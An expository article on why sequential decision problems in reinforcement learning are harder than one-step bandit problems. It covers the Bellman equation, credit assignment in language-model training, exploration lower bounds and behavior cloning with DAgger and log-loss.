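# Sequential decisions and why they are harder to constrain than one-step decisions

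## One-step decisions and sequential decisions

In a sequential decision problem, a decision-maker acts several times, and each action can change the situation in which the next one takes place. Chess and driving are examples. A one-step problem may also come up thousands of times, but the choice made each time has no effect on the next problem. The statistician Herbert Robbins gave the simplest one-step problem its present form in 1952, and operations researchers developed the standard model of the sequential problem, the Markov decision process, in the same decade. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trying actions and receiving rewards, uses both models.

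*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) draws both problems as cause-and-effect diagrams. The sequential diagram adds just one kind of arrow, from the action to the next state. Sequential decisions are hard to learn and hard to keep within limits mostly because each action affects the next state.

### A news page and a board game

The one-step example is a news page that shows one article to each visitor. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) studied such a page at Yahoo in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. For each visitor, the system receives a list of numbers describing that visitor and each article in the current pool, then shows one article. A click scores 1 and no click scores 0, so an article's average score is its click-through rate. The system never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on one of the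 other articles. The next visitor is a different person who doesn't know what the last one saw. On records of more than 33 million past events, the method of Li and colleagues, which used these descriptions, drew 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard method that ignored them.

The sequential example is a game on a four-by-four board. The player has one token and a fixed number of moves, and each move takes the token one square up, down, left or right (a move into the edge leaves it where it was). The player loses one point per move. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) suggests the same penalty for a maze, a reward of −1 per time step, to encourage the shortest path. The bottom right corner is an exit, which earns the player 10 points and ends the game. The bottom left corner holds a coin worth 5 points, which the player can take once.

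The same terms describe both examples. The *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. In the game, the state includes the token's square and whether the coin is still there, because taking the coin changes what a player on that square can expect later. On the news page, the state is the description of the visitor and the articles, and it is called the *context* because the system's actions do not influence it. An *action* is one of the available options, such as a move or an article. A *transition* is the passage from one state to the next, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The *reward* r(s, a) is what the action earns immediately, or earns on average if chance is involved.

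A *policy*, usually written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Following a policy from the first move to the last produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one run. A run is also called an *episode*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, H. The *value* of a state is the expected total reward from that state onward under a given policy, so the square next to the exit is worth 9 points to a player who steps out at once and much less to one who wanders off.

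A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, a horizon and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Gazi and colleagues point out that one can always satisfy this assumption by defining the state as the entire history so far, though the resulting set of states may be far too large to work with. In practice, whoever designs the state has to include whatever information from the past affects the next transition, so the game is no longer Markov if its state omits the coin.

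### Two moves from the end

Suppose two moves remain and the token is on the bottom row, second square from the left. The coin is one step to the left, and the exit is two steps to the right.

| First move | Reward now | Best reward on the second move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, onto the coin | 5 − 1 = 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Right, toward the exit | −1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 |

A *myopic* player, one who optimises only the immediate reward, goes left and finishes with 3 points instead of 8. (Up and down do no better than left.)

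Nothing in this example is uncertain. The player knows every reward and transition but still has to plan, because the value of the first move depends on what the second can achieve. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, distinguishes sequential problems from one-step problems by this need to plan even when you know what every action brings. In a one-step problem, finding the best action is trivial once you have that knowledge.

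Chance alters the numbers but not the method. Say the board is slippery, and every move fails one time in five, leaving the token in place but still costing the point. Begin with the last move. The square beside the exit is now worth −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7. The token's present square is worth −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3, for a late grab at the coin, and the coin's own square, once empty, is worth −1. Now go back to the first move:

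- right gives −1 + 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.2
- left gives 3 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = 2.8

Right still wins, by less.

### The Bellman equation

The same calculation, written for any state and any step, is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a fixed horizon it reads:

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) }

Here Vₕ(s) is the best value that any policy can achieve from state s at step h, the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the value is zero once the run is over. The best action is the one that maximizes the reward now plus the average value of the next state.

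The second term makes this useful because it summarizes everything that could happen after s′ in a single number, which is the same however the token got to s′. So the choice in one state never has to be coordinated with the choice in another. We can compute a value for each state at the last step, where only the immediate reward counts, then work backward one move at a time, using the values already computed. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, likewise emphasizes that although value is a sum over a whole future, possibly an infinite one, the recursion needs only a model of single steps.

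The backward method saves an enormous amount of computation even in the small board game, which has at most 32 states (16 squares, with or without the coin) and four actions. There are 4³² different policies, about 18 billion billion, even counting only those that ignore how many moves are left. For a ten-move game, the backward method evaluates 32 × 4 × 10 = 1,280 combinations of state, action and step. All of this applies to the unconstrained problem, where only total reward matters. A budget shared by several states would make their choices depend on one another again.

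Many problems have no fixed last step, so future rewards are usually weighted by a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Gazi and colleagues explain γ as the probability that a run continues after each step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or ten steps when γ is 0.9. At γ = 0, the decision-maker considers only the immediate reward. In the two-move example without slipping, left is worth 4 − γ and right is worth −1 + 9γ, so right is better only when γ is above one half. When γ is below one half, the planner goes left and takes the coin.

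### The contextual bandit as an MDP with horizon one

When H = 1, the second term of the Bellman equation disappears, leaving V(s) = maxₐ r(s, a). The agent looks at the state and takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is a *contextual bandit*, and the news page is an example. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of them must choose among unknown payouts, and "contextual" means that the gambler sees some information before each pull.) Gazi and colleagues define it as an MDP with a horizon of one. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) defines it the same way and adds that acting myopically is sufficient there, which was not true of the board game.

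A news page serves millions of visitors, but the horizon is one because each visitor counts as a separate one-step episode. Murphy instead keeps the visitors in one long sequence and requires that the next context depend neither on the action nor on the previous context. P(s′ | s, a) then reduces to P(s′), and the second term of the Bellman equation is the same whichever article the system shows. That term therefore cannot change which action is best, so both definitions lead to the same choice of article.

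The probability of a trajectory is the probability of the first state, times π(a₁ | s₁), times P(s₂ | s₁, a₁), times π(a₂ | s₂), and so on to the end of the run. In an MDP, changing the policy at step one therefore changes which states turn up at step two. On the news page, changing the policy changes which articles people see but not the mix of visitors.

What the system has learned does carry over from visitor to visitor. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The system has tried two of them a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with 2 successes. If it always takes the option with the best average, it will probably stay with the first one forever, although the third still has about an 18 percent chance of being the best. A learner therefore has to give up some immediate reward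 for information even in a one-step problem, and choosing myopically is enough only once the click rates are known. Murphy notes that the bandit becomes an MDP if one treats the learner's beliefs as a state. The problem is one-step because the visitors don't change in response to the system's choices.

### Telling them apart

A problem is sequential if the action changes the next context, or the options or budget left for later. Otherwise it is one-step, however often it recurs.

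Medical treatment can be a one-step or a sequential decision, though the drugs and medical records may be identical in both cases, and Seldin uses it to distinguish the two. A doctor who treats a series of different patients faces a contextual bandit, where the medical record is the context and treating one patient doesn't affect the state of the next. A doctor who treats the same patient repeatedly faces an MDP, because each treatment changes the patient's state for the next treatment.

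For phone apps that send health prompts, the answer to the test is yes, although they look more like the news page. The app makes a small choice each time, to send a prompt or not, based on readings such as heart rate or reported stress. But the same person receives all the prompts, and they alter that person's condition. Gazi and colleagues also warn that poor delivery can lead people to disengage completely, for instance by removing the app, which leaves no later choices to make.

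A daily budget also makes online advertising a sequential problem. Murphy gives online advertising as a standard application of contextual bandits, and without a budget the description fits well, because the visitors are independent and showing an ad to one doesn't affect the next. But suppose the advertiser pays for each display from a fixed sum, and has enough left for only one more. Two more visitors are coming, the first with a 2 percent chance of clicking and the second with a 5 percent chance. The myopic policy spends the money on the first visitor and misses the better chance. The visitors are still independent, but the state now has to include the money left.

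Real cases can't always be clearly classified as one-step or sequential. Li and colleagues claim only that independence might be a reasonable assumption for *different* users, and a page that serves the same readers every morning may well shape what they want to read the next day. Whether to call that a bandit problem is a judgement about how large the effect is and how much harm ignoring it would do.

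At each step, a designer can record a *cost*, such as harm or money spent, in addition to the reward. The designer sets a *limit* on the cost, often on its total over a run.

Sequential dependence makes it harder both to learn well and to stay within limits. Learning is harder because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and because an early mistake changes the states that the system encounters later. Staying within limits is harder because an action that is harmless in itself can use up the allowance that later actions need, or lead to a state from which every continuation breaks the limit.

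## Why delayed consequences make learning harder

A click on the news page can only be a response to the article that the system has just shown. But suppose a program playing the board game reaches the exit on its eighth move and learns only its final score, 2 points. A shorter route would have earned more, so some of the eight moves were detours, but the score would be the same whichever moves they were. Researchers call the problem of working out which actions earned a later reward *credit assignment*. Exploration is a separate difficulty, because the program must first find by chance a sequence of actions that earns any reward.

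### One reward for many actions

A policy-gradient method starts from a policy with adjustable parameters, plays some runs, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that seems to raise the expected total reward. REINFORCE, the simplest such method, estimates that direction from a run as

Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (R − b)

Here R is the run's total reward and b is a baseline, such as the average total reward of other runs. The factor ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. When a run's total reward exceeds the baseline, the update makes every action in that run more likely, including detours. These updates are right on average, because useful actions appear more often in good runs than in bad ones, but the update from any single run is very noisy.

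Take a task with 100 steps and two options at each step, one worth 1 point and the other worth nothing. The program chooses at random and sees only the total. If there were just one step, trying each option once would settle the matter. With 100 steps, the right option at step 40 still adds exactly 1 point, but the other 99 choices push the total up and down with a standard deviation of about 5. It takes about 400 runs before the 1-point difference is twice as large as its standard error. (The same 400 runs serve for all 100 steps, so here the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps.)

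*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, notes that the variance of the gradient estimate depends on the baseline, on how the terms for different actions vary together, and on which trajectories the policy produces, so no multiplier based on the horizon alone holds everywhere. As a rule of thumb, the survey suggests that if all T actions in a run share one baseline, the variance grows as T times the variance of the total reward, and the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one.

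### How value estimates reduce the noise

Most of the noise in the 100-step task comes from what happens at other steps. A program that knows roughly what each state is worth can leave much of it out. Write Q(s, a) for the *action value*, the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The *advantage* of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better it is than what the policy does there on average. After a single step, the program can estimate the advantage as

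δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

(with a discount factor in front of V(s′) if there is one).

For example, in the slippery version of the board game, the token's square was worth 5.2 points under the best policy with two moves left. If the token moves right successfully, the player loses a point and lands on a square worth 7, so δ = −1 + 7 − 5.2 = 0.8. If it slips, δ = −1 + 3 − 5.2 = −3.2. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these average to zero because the best policy also moves right. Moving left gives −2.2 on success and −3.2 on a slip, an average of −2.4. The program can therefore grade the first move as soon as the token lands. Luck on the second move doesn't affect the grade because V already averages over it.

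But the program also has to learn V, and while V is wrong the grades are biased. Generalized advantage estimation, a standard compromise between bias and noise, adds up the values of δ from the current step onward, with weights that shrink for later steps. If the weights shrink fast, the estimate has little noise but includes any error in the value of the next state. If they don't shrink at all, the estimate uses the whole observed total, including its noise. A one-step problem doesn't need this compromise because it has no next state to evaluate.

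### Credit assignment in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Zhang treats this as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the only reward comes at the end, when a checker marks the final answer right or wrong. An answer to a hard competition mathematics problem can run from 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens. Agents, which use tools and respond to the results over many turns, produce even longer runs. In one setup on SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairing real software, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

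PPO, a widely used training method, learns a value function to grade individual tokens, but an accurate one is hard to train for sequences of this length. GRPO, the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, has no value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. A mistake that the model later corrected therefore gets the same credit as the correction.

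Zhang judges that giving every step the same end-of-run reward works reasonably well for single answers, because they contain few critical decisions relative to their length, but less well for agents. One wrong tool call on turn 3 can spoil a run, and the dozens of sound actions that follow then receive the same penalty. The survey cites RAGEN, a study in which agents trained on end-of-run rewards began repeating the same actions, but treats it as evidence that this failure can happen, not as a general law.

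Most of the finer methods try to estimate something like V. VinePPO stops partway through an answer, has the model finish it several times from that point, and uses the average result as the point's value. Math-Shepherd samples continuations in the same way to label the steps of a solution, then uses the labels to train a *process reward model*, which scores steps directly. Both methods require going back to an earlier point and continuing from there. That is fairly easy with text, but a web page may have changed since the agent last loaded it, and rerunning a tool takes time and money. AgentPRM therefore learns its values from the differences between successive turns. The AgentPRM paper reports that this was eight times as sample-efficient as sampling continuations.

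Another approach is to train only on the decisions that matter most. CARL uses the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for importance and updates the policy only where the model was uncertain. In its own tests, it matched full training with 72 percent fewer gradient updates. But uncertain decisions aren't always important, and Zhang shows that the record of a run may not reveal which decisions mattered. Suppose a hidden condition determined which of two actions the agent took, and every run succeeded. The same record could come from a world where the first action helps or one where it harms, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Someone would have to restore the earlier situation, including the hidden condition, and try the other action.

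### The combination lock

All of these methods assume that some runs do better than others. That assumption fails in a standard example from the theory of exploration. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a "combination lock" with H steps and two actions at each step. The right action leads to the next position, and the wrong one leads to a dead end for the rest of the episode. Only a player who gets all H steps right collects a reward.

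Random play opens a 20-step lock with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes, and a 30-step lock about once in a billion. Until the first success, every run scores zero, so the factor R − b in the policy gradient is also zero and the policy doesn't change. *Curious Explorer* (2021) makes this point about a similar puzzle, in which one action in four leads forward and the others lead back. Better credit assignment can't help before the first success, because no run has earned a reward to attribute to its actions.

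A common exploration rule, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. This works on bandits, but inefficiently. Its regret, the total reward lost compared with following the best policy from the start, is of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, while the best methods have regret of order √T. For a million rounds, that means about 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants. On the combination lock, the regret of ε-greedy is exponential in H, because its random deviations are independent of one another but must be correct at every step of the same episode.

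A program can instead record where each action led and always head for the nearest action it hasn't tried. It is programmed to assume that the lock works the same way every time, and it can detect the dead end. In the first episode it tries actions until one leads to the dead end, say at step 3. In the next episode it repeats the first two steps, takes the other action at step 3, and continues with untried actions from there. It can fail at most once per step, so it opens the 20-step lock by the 21st episode at the latest.

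Most problems are less predictable, and one try is not enough to judge an action. The general method is to add an *exploration bonus* to the reward of actions that the program has seldom tried. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization* (2018) gives the usual form for a bandit, a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the program has tried the action. After 100 tries, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one. In an MDP, the program counts tries separately for each state, and the bonus is also proportional to H because a poor action can lose the rewards of all the remaining steps. The Bellman equation then includes these bonuses in the values of earlier steps. An untried action at step 15 makes the state at step 15 look valuable, which makes the action at step 14 that leads there look valuable, and so on back to the start, so the program plans a whole route to the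 untried action.

With bonuses of this kind, the regret is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and H. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) proves such a bound for Q-learning, which updates its estimates of action values without building a model of the transitions. The proof also depends on giving recent estimates more weight than a plain average would, because the early ones rest on poor guesses about later steps. This weighting keeps the regret from growing exponentially in H.

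### How many episodes a long horizon requires

The lock is hard for a bad method. In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal asked whether even the best possible method needs more data as the horizon grows. They found it puzzling that people who work with long horizons find them very hard, while the best bounds on the amount of data depended on the horizon only superficially. They suspected that technical assumptions in those bounds had hidden the difficulty.

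One such assumption concerned the size of rewards. If every step can earn up to 1 point, a 100-step episode can earn 100, so losses grow just because the scale does. A fair comparison with bandits requires the total reward per episode to be at most 1, whatever the number of steps, H. Earlier analyses mostly ensured this by capping the reward at each step at 1/H. That cap excludes problems like the lock, which is hard because its single large reward comes at the end.

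Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that when only the total reward is capped, a learner needs on the order of SAH/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best one, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. In a contextual bandit, which is a one-step problem, a learner needs about SA/ε² episodes if there are S contexts. If the conjecture is right, a 100-step problem would require about 100 times as many episodes as a one-step problem with the same number of states and actions.

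The conjecture turned out to be false. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) had already provided a partial result with an algorithm called EULER, whose main regret term does not contain H, although its other terms do. In 2020 Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade found a method whose number of episodes grows only logarithmically with H. It showed that this was possible, but it was not practical, because its computing time was exponential and its episode count grew as S⁵A⁴/ε³. Zhang and colleagues, comparing reinforcement learning with bandits, then achieved a logarithmic dependence on H with an efficient algorithm that uses exploration bonuses. The table gives regret over K episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms.

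| Problem and result | Regret |
|---|---|
| Contextual bandit, lower bound for any method | √(SAK) |
| MDP, conjectured lower bound (false) | √(SAHK) |
| MDP, EULER | √(SAK) + S²AH + S^(3/2)AH^(3/2) |
| MDP, Zhang and colleagues | √(SAK) + S²A |

The extra term S²A doesn't grow with the number of episodes K, so it matters less as K increases. For a problem the size of the board game, with 32 states and four actions, both terms equal 4,096 at K = 131,072. The bandit term is larger after that point, but before it the bound allows the sequential problem to be harder.

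A long horizon doesn't make learning much harder, partly because longer episodes contain more data. A 100-step episode provides 100 observations of transitions, all governed by the same probabilities P(s′ | s, a). The cap on total reward also limits the variance. The variances contributed by each step add up to the variance of the total, which stays below 1 however long the episode is. Much of the proof by Zhang and colleagues is devoted to bounding this sum for values that the program has only estimated.

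Later papers removed the logarithm too. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined whether it was necessary, and the first bounds without H were exponential in the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) reduced the regret bound to √(S⁹A³K). *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (July 2026) matched the bandit term √(SAK) with no dependence on H, after an initial phase whose regret is polynomial in the other quantities.

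These are strong results, but the conditions attached to them matter. The transition probabilities must not vary with the step number. If they do, each step has its own table of probabilities to learn, one episode gives only one observation for each table, and Zhang and colleagues note that an extra factor of √H is then unavoidable. The bounds also count episodes. Two hundred episodes of a one-step problem are 200 actions, whereas 200 episodes of a 1,000-step problem are 200,000. Where an episode is a year of treating one patient, the difference is hard to ignore. (A limit on cost changes the amount of data needed once more.)

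The learner must also be able to keep a separate record for every state, so S has to be small. In the combination lock, S grows with the horizon. A 20-step lock has 22 states, one for each position plus the dead end and the open lock. The bound of Zhang and colleagues contains no power of H, but a longer lock still takes longer to learn because it has more states. This growth is polynomial, much slower than the 2^H of random play. But in chess or in a conversation, almost every run passes through states the program has never seen, so a bound that depends on S is useless.

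### When there are too many states to tabulate

A program facing too many states has to generalize from the ones it has seen. The simplest way is to describe each state and action by a list of d numbers, called *features*, written φ(s, a), and to assume that the optimal action value is a weighted sum of them:

Q*(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

The program is given the features and has to learn the d weights. The one-step version of this problem is a *linear bandit*, for which a number of samples polynomial in d is enough, regardless of the number of contexts or actions. One might hope for a similar bound in a sequential problem, perhaps with an extra factor for the horizon.

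Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that planning can take exponentially many queries even when the optimal action values are a linear function of d known features. In the worst case, any method that reliably finds good actions needs a number of queries exponential in d or in the number of steps H, whichever is smaller, even with a simulator that lets the program pick any state and action and see what follows.

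In a linear bandit, each reward is a noisy sample of the quantity that is linear in the features, so every trial gives information about the weights. In an MDP, the linear quantity is the value of an action *followed by optimal play*. The program can't sample that value because it doesn't yet know how to play optimally. It observes only the immediate reward and the results of its own later choices, which may be poor, and those results aren't guaranteed to be linear in the features. It can still work backward from the last step, where there is no later play, but then it fits each earlier step's weights to estimates from the step after, and the errors can multiply.

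Weisz and colleagues construct a problem that makes the multiplication as bad as possible. There are exponentially many actions, and one secret action is the best in nearly every state. The actions' feature vectors are almost perpendicular, so trying one action gives almost no information about the rest. (Exponentially many vectors can be nearly perpendicular in d dimensions, though only d can be exactly so.) A wrong action earns nothing until the last step, where the secret action's effect on the rewards is exponentially small and obscured by random noise. Each step back toward the start enlarges the difference in value between the secret action and the others by a factor of nearly √d, until it reaches at least a quarter of a point at the first step. The program therefore has to find the secret action among exponentially many or collect exponentially many samples of the last step's rewards.

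The same paper gives a method that needs about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² queries to come within δ of the best policy, where H is the horizon and d is the number of features. At H = 1 this is d²/δ², which is polynomial in d, as it is for a bandit. With ten features, the factor d^(H+1) grows from 100 at H = 1 to a million at H = 5 and 100 billion at H = 10.

The example relies on an extremely small difference at the last step. If the best action always beats the second best by a clear margin, the problem becomes easy with a simulator, but not for a program that must play each episode from the start. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) proved the second result in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*. In their example, the best action is always ahead by at least 1/24, and the number of samples needed is still exponential in the smaller of d and H.

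Their argument is close to the combination lock. At every step, any action the program takes may lead to a terminal state where there is nothing left to learn. The chance of avoiding that state is at most 3/4 per step, so at most (3/4)^H over an episode of H steps, which is less than one in a million for H = 50. The program can learn about the best action only by taking it or by surviving to the last step, and the best action is again one of exponentially many. A simulator removes the difficulty because the program can query the last step directly, which it cannot do with real patients or real conversations. Wang and colleagues point out that, by contrast, the known data requirements of problems with few states are nearly the same with and without a simulator.

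These results describe worst cases built for the purpose, and both constructions need an enormous number of actions. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) reports that exponential lower bounds also hold when the number of actions is only polynomial in d, provided that the program has access to a state's features only after sampling it. However, a polynomial number of samples is enough if the optimal values of both states and actions are linear in the features and the number of actions is a small constant.

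Even with enough data, learning can be impractical because the computation takes too long. Kane and colleagues studied problems with three actions, predictable transitions and random rewards, in which an agent can collect enough samples to learn. They built these problems from 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, so that an agent that earns a high reward has in effect found a solution. If 3-SAT is as hard as computer scientists generally believe, the computing time must grow exponentially in a power of d or H. Ordinary linear regression, the one-step counterpart, is easy in both data and computation.

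The gap in data requirements closes again under stronger assumptions about the transitions. In *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) proved a regret bound nearly independent of H, even with infinitely many states, when the transition probabilities are linear in known features. This is a much stronger assumption than linear optimal values, because the features must capture where each action leads as well as how good it is.

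## How early errors change later steps

A program can avoid much of the search for rewards by copying an expert. In *imitation learning*, it learns a policy from recorded runs by the expert. The simplest version, *behavior cloning*, treats predicting the expert's action in each recorded state as a separate one-step problem.

Suppose an expert at the board game starts in the top left corner and always goes along the top edge and then down the right side. The recordings cover those seven squares and none of the other nine. If the program moves down too early even once, it lands on a square the recordings don't cover. It then has to guess its next move, which may take it to more squares without examples. Researchers call this mismatch between the states a program learned from and the states it acts in *distribution shift*, and a badly chosen article on the news page does not cause it.

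### From εH to εH²

Let ε be the average probability per step that the program chooses a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. Suppose that ε = 0.01, the number of decisions is H = 50, and each mistake loses one point. In 50 separate one-step problems, the expected loss is εH, or half a point.

In a sequential problem, the worst case is that the program never finds its way back after its first mistake and errs at every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 then costs 50 points, one at step 2 costs 49, and so on. Weighting each of these costs by 0.01 and adding them up gives 0.01 × (50 + 49 + … + 1) = 12.75 points. (The exact figure is 10.9, because a run can have only one first mistake.)

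The expected loss can be larger still, because ε = 0.01 is only the average error rate over the H = 50 steps. The program might copy the expert perfectly at every step except the first, where it errs with probability 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Half of all runs then go wrong immediately and lose all 50 points, so the expected loss is 25 points. This equals εH², which is 50 times the loss in the one-step case.

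Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the horizon in this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated the result as an extra loss of at most εH² when no step loses more than one point, and noted that some problems reach this bound.

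Many mistakes are less serious because they can be corrected, as when a driver who drifts toward the edge of the road steers back. If one wrong action can add at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most uεH, which is 1.5 points in the example if u is 3. But ε has to be the error rate on the states that the *program* visits. The expert's ability to recover doesn't help a program whose training data contains no examples of the expert recovering.

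### Collecting corrections with DAgger

DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects those missing examples. It starts with ordinary cloning. Then the program acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labeled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats. Because the program's own mistakes determine which states are added, the data gradually comes to cover the states in which the program will have to act.

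Ross and colleagues compared plain cloning with DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering. With plain cloning, more laps of demonstrations did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 one-lap rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings didn't show what to do right next to an obstacle.

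In a third test, the program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for each letter to help with the next. Cloning got 83.6 percent of the letters right and DAgger 85.5 percent. The gain was small, and Ross and colleagues observe that the program's earlier output is only a small part of its input here. Most of the input is the image of the next letter, which earlier guesses don't change.

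DAgger requires an expert who is available throughout training and can say what to do in unusual situations. It also requires letting a partly trained policy act, which is acceptable in a racing game but could harm a patient.

### When imitation has no horizon penalty

The εH² bound takes the error rate per step as given, so it doesn't account for how small that rate becomes when the demonstrations are long and therefore contain more data. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyzed the error rate and its accumulation over steps together, and found that cloning with the right loss often has no horizon penalty.

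That loss is the *logarithmic loss*, −log π(a | s) for each recorded action a in state s. It is already the standard choice for training language models. Added up over a run, it measures how improbable the expert's whole sequence of actions is under the policy. Minimizing it therefore fits whole runs, whereas counting wrong predictions controls only the average error per step. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, the loss in expected total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

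8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here R is the highest possible total reward for a run, |Π| is the number of policies the program can choose from, and n is the number of recorded runs. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most about 15 percent of R, whether a run has 50 steps or 5,000.

The proof is based on the first disagreement between the expert and the copy. Until then, both have been in the same states, so a run is equally likely to contain a disagreement whichever of them is acting. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, so if one run in 100 contains one, the expected loss is at most 1 percent of R, however badly the copy behaves afterwards. An average error of ε per step allows disagreements in up to a fraction εH of runs, which is why the older bound has an extra factor of H.

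If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H, not H². Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which no method can avoid this linear growth, even one that can ask the expert questions during training. So DAgger has no general advantage here in how the loss grows with the horizon.

The result requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates and that the number of candidates not grow with H. The second condition normally holds when one set of parameters serves every step, as in a language model. The penalty comes back in three cases:

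- If each step has its own separate policy, ln|Π| grows with H, and the loss is again of order H² when every step can earn a point. DAgger can help in this case.
- If the expert acts partly at random and every step can earn a point, the number of recordings needed can grow as H². It grows only as H if no single action changes the expected total by much.
- If no candidate matches the expert exactly, the remaining error per step can again cost up to RH times its size.

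I would expect the last case to be common, because people rarely behave exactly like any policy that a program can represent.

Foster and colleagues trained their own experts and gave the imitators the same kind of network, so that an imitator could match its expert. With rewards scaled to keep the total comparable, the loss did not grow noticeably with the number of steps for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow when a language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer sequences required a more complicated policy, and so a larger set of candidate policies.

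### Continuous actions

A copy can match an expert's chess move exactly, but it will almost never match a steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the log-loss result depends on a measure of error that counts an angle wrong by a thousandth of a degree the same as any other wrong angle. With a deterministic expert and continuous actions, that measure cannot be made small. The copy deviates slightly at nearly every step, so its performance depends on whether those deviations grow.

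When a learner imitates recordings of an expert, its early errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, even in a stable system, where the effect of a single nudge fades exponentially fast. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two such systems, each with an expert who keeps it stable but would destabilize the other. The learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match the recorded actions. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the recordings well destabilizes one of the systems, and its small errors multiply there.

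The theorem covers every method that learns only from such recordings and returns a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on the state, but it describes the worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions and showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

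In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, so that the recordings include small deviations and the expert's responses to them. This keeps errors from growing exponentially without consulting the expert again, even if the system is unstable when left alone. In a simulation of a running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

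If the system is stable on its own, *action chunking* is enough, according to the same paper. The policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. This can help because a policy that reacts to every small deviation can amplify it.

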